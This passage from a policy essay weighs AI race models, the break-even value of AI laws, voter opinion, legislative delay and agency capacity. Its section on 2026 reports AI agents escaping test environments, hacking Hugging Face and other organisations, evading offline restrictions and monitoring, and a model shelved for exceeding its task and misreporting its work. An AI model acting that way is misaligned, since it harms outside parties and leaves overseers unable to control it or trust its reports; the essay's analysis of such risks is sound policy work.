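Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. In his model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A lab that goes faster profits sooner and is more likely to win the market, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that ruins all three. Each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent when the labs race. It would fall to 12 per cent if they stopped competing for the market but still ignored two-thirds of the risk, and to 33 per cent if they counted all of the risk to the three labs but still competed. A common speed limit that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lower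 it to 6 per cent.

Gan says that these numbers describe a scenario. He took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and when he starts from 25 per cent, each lab's disregard for the others' losses matters more on average than competition does. His model also leaves out harm to anyone but the labs. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that liability alone would be enough, because a court that made each lab pay for the risk it imposes on the others would not end the race for the market.

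### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already shown how competition could make developers reckless even if they would lose everything in a disaster. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

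After that, only the winner's safety matters, however careful the other teams were. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

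Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the team loses ε/n on average. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

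More teams and more hostility therefore make a disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because ability then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners. The following table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
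|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Oddly, letting teams know more about each other's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, which is just risky enough that overtaking it isn't worth the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks to try to win. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but there is an exception when capabilities are private and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is high. Extra teams then make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be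 a weak team.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hits all teams equally. The teams in the model know this and still cut corners. The model leaves out bystanders, and a team that could survive a disaster at bystanders' expense would have even less reason to be careful.

The model's weakness is that each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms risk a disaster whenever the better of their two AIs is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the leader can profitably wait for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm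 expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that when risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

This is the best theoretical argument for relying on companies, but it requires them to recognise the danger, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. Such firms may not slow down for a risk that is far too high for everyone else, and a rule could add most in those cases.

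Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model also leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 model. If firms can hide their progress for a while, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. This matters for any law that requires developers to disclose what their unreleased systems can do. Developers release AI systems every few months and watch one another closely, which is more like the 2026 model, but a short final sprint with no time to respond would be more like the 2013 one.

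Experimental evidence is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a short, simplified race and found that players' positions in the race and their opponents' behaviour affected how safely they played. But those findings came from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own payoffs.

In Gan's model, one careful company can lower the risk of catastrophe, though not by much. If a single lab slows almost to a stop, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by the common speed limit. But Gan assumes that every lab obeys that limit perfectly. An actual law would add less than the difference between the two results, because compliance would be imperfect.

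### What companies did in 2026

In mid-July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* describes several agents that used a previously unknown bug to escape while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the attack surprised OpenAI officials. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

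Both companies already had safety staff and published policies, but neither kept its models inside a test, and outsiders suffered the intrusions. Because two leading developers had the same kind of failure, it is hard to blame one unusually careless company. To their credit, both companies told the public, but the public can't count incidents that a company fails to notice or doesn't disclose.

OpenAI then halted some training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed the largest training run it had ever planned. It kept much of the work on its next major model, Astra, suspended because the model might cross OpenAI's own warning threshold for hacking ability. It also adopted a monitoring system that adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. Anthropic announced in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external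 cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These measures took time and money in a competitive market, so companies will sometimes slow down without a law forcing them to. But the companies acted after the attacks, and each decided what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI's first round of changes also wasn't enough. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious warning within 30 minutes. People seem to have acted on the alarm more slowly than that. OpenAI then stopped training,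 evaluation and other tool-using work with its most powerful models until it had better precautions.

At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

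OpenAI's decision is the strongest evidence for self-restraint, because the company acted before the public could use the model, and the day before its annual developer conference. But safety and sales both favored the decision, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. It is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that customers love and that is dangerous in ways they cannot see.

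Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model would do the same, since it is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic has a reasonable case for the change, because a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But a promise that lapses in a close race gives people little protection when they most need it. A law can bind the company and its competitors, and the company can't repeal it the way it can drop its own pledge.

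The 2026 record suggests that companies will spend money, even without a law, to respond to embarrassing incidents and fix faults that would annoy customers. Advocates of regulation will overestimate what a law adds if they assume that companies would otherwise do nothing. However, Anthropic's policy is evidence against the assumption, which a sceptic might make, that companies will keep up these efforts in a close race.

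### A break-even rule

A law is worth having if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. In symbols, it helps if

w × h > b × k + c

Here w is the chance that the law works, and h is the risk it removes if it does. The chance that it backfires is b, and k is the risk it adds if it does. The value of lost benefits, such as medicines that arrive later, is c. All of h, k and c must be in the same unit, such as percentage points of the chance of catastrophe. Both h and k are changes from the baseline, so precautions that companies would take anyway make h smaller.

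Suppose, for illustration, that a law has a 30 per cent chance of working, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. It also has a 20 per cent chance of backfiring, which would add 3 points, and the benefits lost because of the law are worth 0.2 points. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 = 0.8 points. So the law does more good than harm in expectation, by 0.4 points, even though it probably won't work.

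If the chance of backfiring, b, is 35 per cent instead, the harm is 0.35 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.25 points, and the law does slightly more harm than good. It breaks even when b is one in three. Two people could agree about the danger of AGI, the quality of the law and its cost, and still vote differently because one puts b at 20 per cent and the other at 35. Nobody can measure b that precisely, so the calculation is useful mainly for finding which number people disagree about.

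Demsetz's fallacies appear in this sum as wrong values. An advocate who imagines the ideal regulator sets w at 1 and b at 0. Someone who forgets that delay has drawbacks sets c at 0. A sceptic who assumes the market is ideal sets h at 0, because he thinks companies have already removed the risk. Most objections to real governments are claims that w is low or that b and k are high. For example, the law might drive research to a less careful country, or give officials a power they abuse.

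The value of h also depends on how companies react. In Gan's model, if safety research became a quarter more productive and companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But companies respond by speeding up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. A law that makes each step of AGI development safer could lose part of its benefit in the same way, unless it also limits speed.

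The example may also overstate how much the law would help. Gan notes that the median estimates of the chance of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. On those estimates, a law that worked would have to remove between two-fifths and four-fifths of the danger to lower it by 4 points. But AP reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and 4 points is about a sixth of that.

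### Pricing delay

A rough conversion puts c in the same unit as extinction risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, the same expected toll as a 0.075-percentage-point chance that everybody dies. If it would prevent all of them, the equivalent would be 0.75 points. The 0.2 points in the example would therefore offset about two years and eight months of delay under the first, modest assumption, and a little over three months under the second, extravagant one.

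This conversion counts only deaths among people alive now. Counting the poverty and illness that AGI might end would make delay look more harmful. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would make delay look much less harmful by comparison, and c is almost zero for someone who gives those generations much weight.

What a law delays also matters. A law can slow the training of new models without stopping anyone from using existing ones. In Gan's model, a shared speed limit frees computing power to serve customers, though they wait longer for better models.

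The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. Gan calculates that at racing speed, each extra month of delay reduces risk by the equivalent of 8.3 percentage points on his measure of accumulated hazard, but by only 1.7 points if the race began with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures depend on safety researchers learning steadily during the delay. If they learn nothing, slower development can increase the risk, because people live longer with systems that are already dangerous. A law that imposes a pause should therefore specify what has to happen during it, or at least leave safety researchers free to work.

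### When the stakes are extinction

Some advocates argue that extinction would be so bad that even a small reduction in its probability justifies almost any law. One can agree with them about how bad extinction would be and still reject that conclusion. Broughel warns policymakers against the advocates' reasoning, which sceptics sometimes call "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands someone's wallet in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

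If extinction is vastly worse than late medicines, c hardly matters. The law must still satisfy w × h > b × k, where both sides measure changes in extinction risk. If b in the earlier example is 45 per cent, the expected reduction in risk is still 1.2 points but the expected increase is 1.35 points, so the law makes extinction more likely overall. Treating extinction as a thousand times worse multiplies both figures by a thousand, so the expected increase is still larger.

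Officials who see the law backfire can repeal it before it has added the full k. Repeal works for a reporting requirement that turns out to be useless, but it works less well if the law has already driven laboratories abroad or given a government powers it won't give back.

People who think the danger is small have particular reason to worry that a law will backfire, because it cannot remove more risk than there is. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, a law with a 30 per cent chance of working reduces it by at most 0.15 percentage points on average, and a 5 per cent chance of adding 3 points cancels that out. Someone who puts the danger at 75 per cent has less reason to worry about this, because a law could remove far more risk than it could add.

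## Whether voters and legislatures can make the rule in time

Sceptics doubt that voters can judge something as technical as AGI, and that legislatures can pass a law before the technology has moved on. The evidence supports the doubt about legislatures more than the doubt about voters.

### How much voters need to understand

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why sensible people learn little about politics. Suppose the better candidate would make a voter $10,000 better off, and one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Working out which candidate is better is then worth a tenth of a cent to that voter. Economists call this rational ignorance, and it applies less to people who care about strangers. If the better candidate would make each of 330 million Americans $100 better off, and the voter values their gains as much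 as his own, the same vote is worth $3,300. An unselfish voter therefore has good reason to study a danger that threatens everyone, provided the candidates differ on it.

Ignorance also does less harm if people's mistakes are random. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that the majority of a large group can be right far more often than its individual members. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has a 49 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

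Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks voters are often in the second position. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he compared how ordinary Americans and professional economists answered the same questions in 1996. The public was much more likely to blame foreign trade and layoffs for economic trouble, even after he adjusted for differences such as income and ideology. Caplan thinks people keep such beliefs because they find them satisfying, and because a mistaken vote does almost no harm to the person who casts it.

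His method requires experts who broadly agree. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger of AGI, so the method can't measure the public's bias about it. His results are more useful for predicting which AI laws voters will like. People who overrate the harm done by labour-saving machines will press for laws that protect jobs, and those laws may do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AGI.

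The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are even more pessimistic. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that people vote mostly out of loyalty to a group, such as a party or a religion, and adopt its opinions on particular issues. They also doubt that voters punish failure sensibly. In their best-known example, New Jersey beach towns turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 after shark attacks he could not have prevented. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) disputed that finding after examining more attacks and more elections.

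Defenders of democracy reply that voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, which doesn't require them to understand policy. American voters seem to have done this in November 2026, when CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that about three-quarters were dissatisfied or angry with the country's direction.

This reply works well for prices, which everyone sees, and badly for disasters that have not happened yet. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward politicians for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. This is the finding about voters most relevant to AGI, because voters cannot see a catastrophe that a politician prevented, and after an irreversible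 one there might be no election in which to punish the politicians who failed to prevent it.

Citizens' assemblies try to overcome ignorance by choosing people by lot and giving them time to question experts. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 citizens for three weekends to advise on AI in the European Union. In Britain, the eleven members of the People's Panel on AI followed the events around the government's 2023 AI safety summit and called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a cheaper version, a questionnaire that describes AI's benefits and the concerns about it before asking for opinions.

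These exercises suggest that ordinary people can give considered advice on how much risk to accept and whom to trust with the decision. Neither panel had to judge whether a particular model was safe to train. A legislature can reasonably ask voters what a law should achieve and get the technical details elsewhere.

### What Americans say about AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey that asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight per cent said too little and 8 per cent said too much.

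Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast, and the summer's accidents seem to have made little difference. In February 2026, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent said "too fast" in a poll published in October, after the July attack on Hugging Face. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, conducted the poll. The comparison is rough because the two polls offered different answer choices. In 2023, 72 per cent of 1,001 voters told an advocacy group's pollster that they would prefer to slow AI down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

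Individual opinions are less settled than these averages. Annenberg asked 1,241 people twice, four months apart, about AI's likely effect on the country. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people changed their answers while the overall result barely moved. We would expect this from Condorcet's argument if much of the change was random, though a steady average can still be wrong.

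Poll results on AI risk depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about the level of risk, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. An advocate who quotes only the Quinnipiac figure will overstate the public's fear of extinction.

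Support for regulation also crosses party lines. In the Annenberg survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Achen and Bartels would expect the gap between the parties to grow if their leaders keep disagreeing about AI.

People are much less sure who should write the rules. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states and a third were unsure. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 voters that also offered the industry as an answer, and 28 per cent chose the industry, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*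 reports another Fox News poll, in which 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, yet about eight in ten wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Many Americans therefore want the government to regulate AI but expect it to do so badly, and many experts hold roughly the same view.

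CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A treaty or tighter export controls might reconcile those wishes, but a purely domestic speed limit would not.

### What the midterms were about

Voters broadly support regulation, but they rank AI below most other issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1 per cent of voters named AI as their most important issue and another 3 per cent put it second. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that in October, 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of the 16 issues.

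The exit polls in November seemed to show something stronger. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that in NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts of the poll say the question asked about AI and data centres together. If so, the answers don't show which of the two voters had in mind.

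Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, but there are good reasons to think they were objecting mostly to the buildings rather than to AI. The article reports its own August survey, which asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its makers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which support for a local data centre fell from 37 per cent to 23 per cent if it would add $5 to the monthly electricity bill.

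Annenberg's two surveys best separate opposition to data centres from opinions about AI. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months, while opinions on AI regulation and AI's effect on the country hardly changed. If people opposed data centres mainly because they feared AI, both should have changed. Still, the two attitudes are related among individuals. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

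The new Congress can therefore claim a mandate to restrict data centres. Its mandate on AGI is weaker, since most voters want something done about it but few will base their vote on it. Legislators could satisfy many of them with a law about electricity bills. Such a law might also slow AI training, but it would apply equally to a data centre that stores hospital records.

### Sixty-three months in Europe

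The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented test of how fast a legislature can make binding rules for advanced AI. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because they can be used for all of these tasks and many others. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models.

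| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adds duties for general-purpose models | 26 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
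| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | 87 |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and METR's earlier work found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it doubles nine times in 63 months, or grows about 500-fold. Recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months, which would mean almost 16 doublings, or more than 50,000-fold growth. The rate rose during those 63 months, so the actual growth was probably between the two.

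These figures make the Act look more out of date than it is. An AI that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Companies also started to adapt before the Commission could fine them, and several leading developers signed its code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Some parts of the Act are easy to update, such as the compute threshold for the strictest duties, which the Commission can change without a new law.

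Still, the original proposal missed the most important kind of AI, and the Parliament noticed only because ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still being negotiated. If the Union had legislated faster, it might have finished a law aimed at uses such as hiring software and then had to start again.

The European Union can also move quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the change took effect about eight months later, in July 2026, days before many of those duties were due to begin. The postponement had a pressing deadline and the support of companies that weren't ready, whereas a new duty usually has neither.

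California is a better guide to what is possible. A state senator introduced a frontier AI safety bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. At four months per doubling, that is still enough time for nearly six doublings.

### Why Congress has not passed a law

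By December 2026 the United States still had no binding federal law on frontier AI. Public opinion has favoured regulation for at least three years, so it can't be the main reason.

A broad AI bill falls under many congressional committees, including those for commerce, energy and the armed forces, and each chair can delay the part that goes to his or her committee. A special committee could handle the whole subject, but it would take power from the existing chairs. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note reports that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against one. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, who had not said where he stood on a joint committee on AI, as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed one.

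A bill that survives the committees then needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because the rules let a minority keep debate going. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 senators in the Congress that begins in January 2027, and at least 259 House members to the Republicans' 173. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants strong AI regulation, also counts 56 Democratic senators, and "at least 250" House members. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need only four Republican senators to reach a vote, and Wiblin thinks getting them is probably achievable.

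The president's veto is a much higher barrier. Trump opposes slowing AI development, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. At least 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat, along with about 31 House Republicans by Lau and colleagues' count. Wiblin fears that a bill weak enough to win those votes might not be worth passing. He suggests attaching smaller measures to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and using hearings to make companies answer questions under oath.

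Some AI-related measures face less resistance. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that covers, among other things, how data centres affect electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also expects bipartisan openings on AI safety, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

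Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. That December Trump signed an executive order setting up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The order could not itself cancel those laws, because only Congress or the courts can.

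Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, argues for preemption on the grounds that when Congress does nothing, it in effect lets California govern AI for 300 million Americans, most of whom cannot vote there. That is a fair democratic complaint, but Frazier would also have Congress stop states from enforcing laws that rest on a very small chance of existential disaster, and he offers little in their place beyond experiments and shared information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are among the few binding American rules for frontier developers. Any federal bill should be compared with a baseline that includes them, because a weak federal law that overrode them could leave developers with fewer duties than if Congress did nothing.

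A federal minimum avoids this problem, because states could still add stricter rules. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting one leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Companies would prefer a single standard, and the bill may need their support to win Republican votes.

Meanwhile the states may act first. The midterms gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments.

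### Laws made after a scare

Wiblin guesses that only another demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. Congress could then act very fast. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, with little time to debate the surveillance powers in it. The government later used one of those powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Congress had set that power to expire but kept renewing it, and did not stop the bulk collection until 2015.

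The American drug law of 1938 turned out much better. In 1937 a company sold an untested medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Reformers had been trying to pass a stricter drug law since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed one and added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators had already argued over the rest of the law for five years, so they did not have to invent it in a hurry.

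The difference supports Wiblin's advice to draft good AI laws before the next accident. He expects that after a serious accident, legislators who know little about AI will take over the subject and the public will want the companies punished. Advocates would then need a simple message, and he thinks it will be "ban superintelligence". A slogan like that can be enough to get a law passed, but the law's drafters would still have to define superintelligence, and the weeks after a disaster are a bad time to start doing that.

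Scares also draw attention to whatever has just gone wrong. Several of the bills that Crowell & Moring list concern hacking by AI agents, which was the harm seen in summer 2026. These bills might do little about a more capable model that behaves well until it no longer has to.

A law passed after a scare is probably better than none if people have already criticised its text and Congress can undo it. A hurried law that grants lasting powers can easily be worse than none, especially if the alternative is another year of careful drafting. But waiting for a scare is a poor plan, because the first serious accident with AGI might be too large to learn from, and a small one might change nothing. More than four months after it happened, the attack on Hugging Face had led to bills, promised investigations and a new House caucus on AI safety, but no federal law.

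## Whether officials can understand and apply the rule

If Congress passes a law on frontier AI, officials will have to decide how it applies to particular models. The company that built a model will usually know far more about it than the officials do, so even diligent and honest officials can make serious mistakes.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is an example. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down, and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the figure to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers reviewing the plane never heard about the change. The FAA had also left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who understood the plane better than anyone at the agency. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

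*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a forum post, predicts that AI companies will pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid certifying them again. Boeing did something similar when it presented the MAX as an update of an older plane, which saved airlines a lot of pilot training. But one reply points out that regulation has made flying extremely safe overall. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, until January 2025, without a major fatal crash. So an agency can do a lot of good even if it depends on companies for its information. An AGI agency may not have decades of accidents to learn from, though, as the FAA did.

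The public also blames officials more for approving a harmful product than for rejecting a useful one, because people harmed by a product can complain to a newspaper, while few find out that a rejected one would have helped them. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines, Henry Miller led the review of the first genetically engineered insulin. In *To America's Health* (2000), he recalled that his team was ready to approve it after four months, when reviews usually took about two and a half years. His supervisor refused to sign because the agency's speed would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor was on holiday and got a more senior official to sign.

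This bias might help an AI agency, since wrongly approving a dangerous AGI could be much worse than delaying a harmless one, but it may not make officials cautious about the worst risks. Blame depends on how visible a harm is, and those risks may be invisible until it is too late. A chatbot that insults a senator makes the news the same day, while a training run that raises the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 3 per cent probably goes unreported, so an official who fears blame has more reason to worry about the chatbot.

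### Two stories about an AI agency

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 essay, tells short stories about how this could go wrong. In one, Alice is a safety researcher at an AI company whose new model is slightly worse than the old one at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. This breaks a fairness rule, so the agency won't allow the release. Alice doesn't think the fault matters much. She worries that the model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored, although she has spent two months looking and found nothing. Congress passed the rules before researchers invented the technique behind the model, and everyone involved knows the rules are out of date. Her manager orders her to work only on getting the agency's approval.

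In another story, two researchers ask for computing power to run a harmless interpretability experiment, which would study what goes on inside a model. The agency refuses without explanation, but approves huge requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors. Officials wrote the forms with those organisations in mind and have dealt with them for years. The researchers don't resemble these usual applicants, and nobody in the story lobbies or bribes anyone. One of the researchers remarks that an agency has procedures rather than goals.

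These stories illustrate what could happen, but they aren't evidence of how often it would. The essay calls them archetypes more than predictions, and supports them with only brief comparisons. For example, it says that American environmental law has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones.

Required safety tests can take researchers away from other safety work, and how much harm this does depends on whether the company hires more people. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and a new law creates work for 40 of them. If the company hires nobody, only 60 are left to look for dangers the law doesn't mention. If it hires 40 more, the old work continues alongside the required tests. A legislator can't force a company to care about unlisted dangers, but can at least keep the list of required tests short and let the agency drop tests that are no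 longer useful.

The problem in the second story is easier to prevent. A law could exempt small experiments, set a deadline for decisions and require written reasons for a refusal. Exempting "safety research" of any size would be riskier, because a company could call almost any project safety research.

### A number that officials can check

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by basing a rule on something officials can measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models above this threshold must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

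Reaching 10^25 operations in a month would take about 9,500 chips. This assumes that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so each chip would do about 1.05 × 10^21 operations. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them for the month would cost about $14 million.

As Hibbard expected, a project of this size is hard to hide, and an official can look for it without understanding what the model can do. This is the main attraction of a compute threshold, and it matters a lot to an agency with few experts.

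But officials still mostly have to rely on the company to report how much computation it used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that figure, or whether the company disclosed all the relevant training runs.

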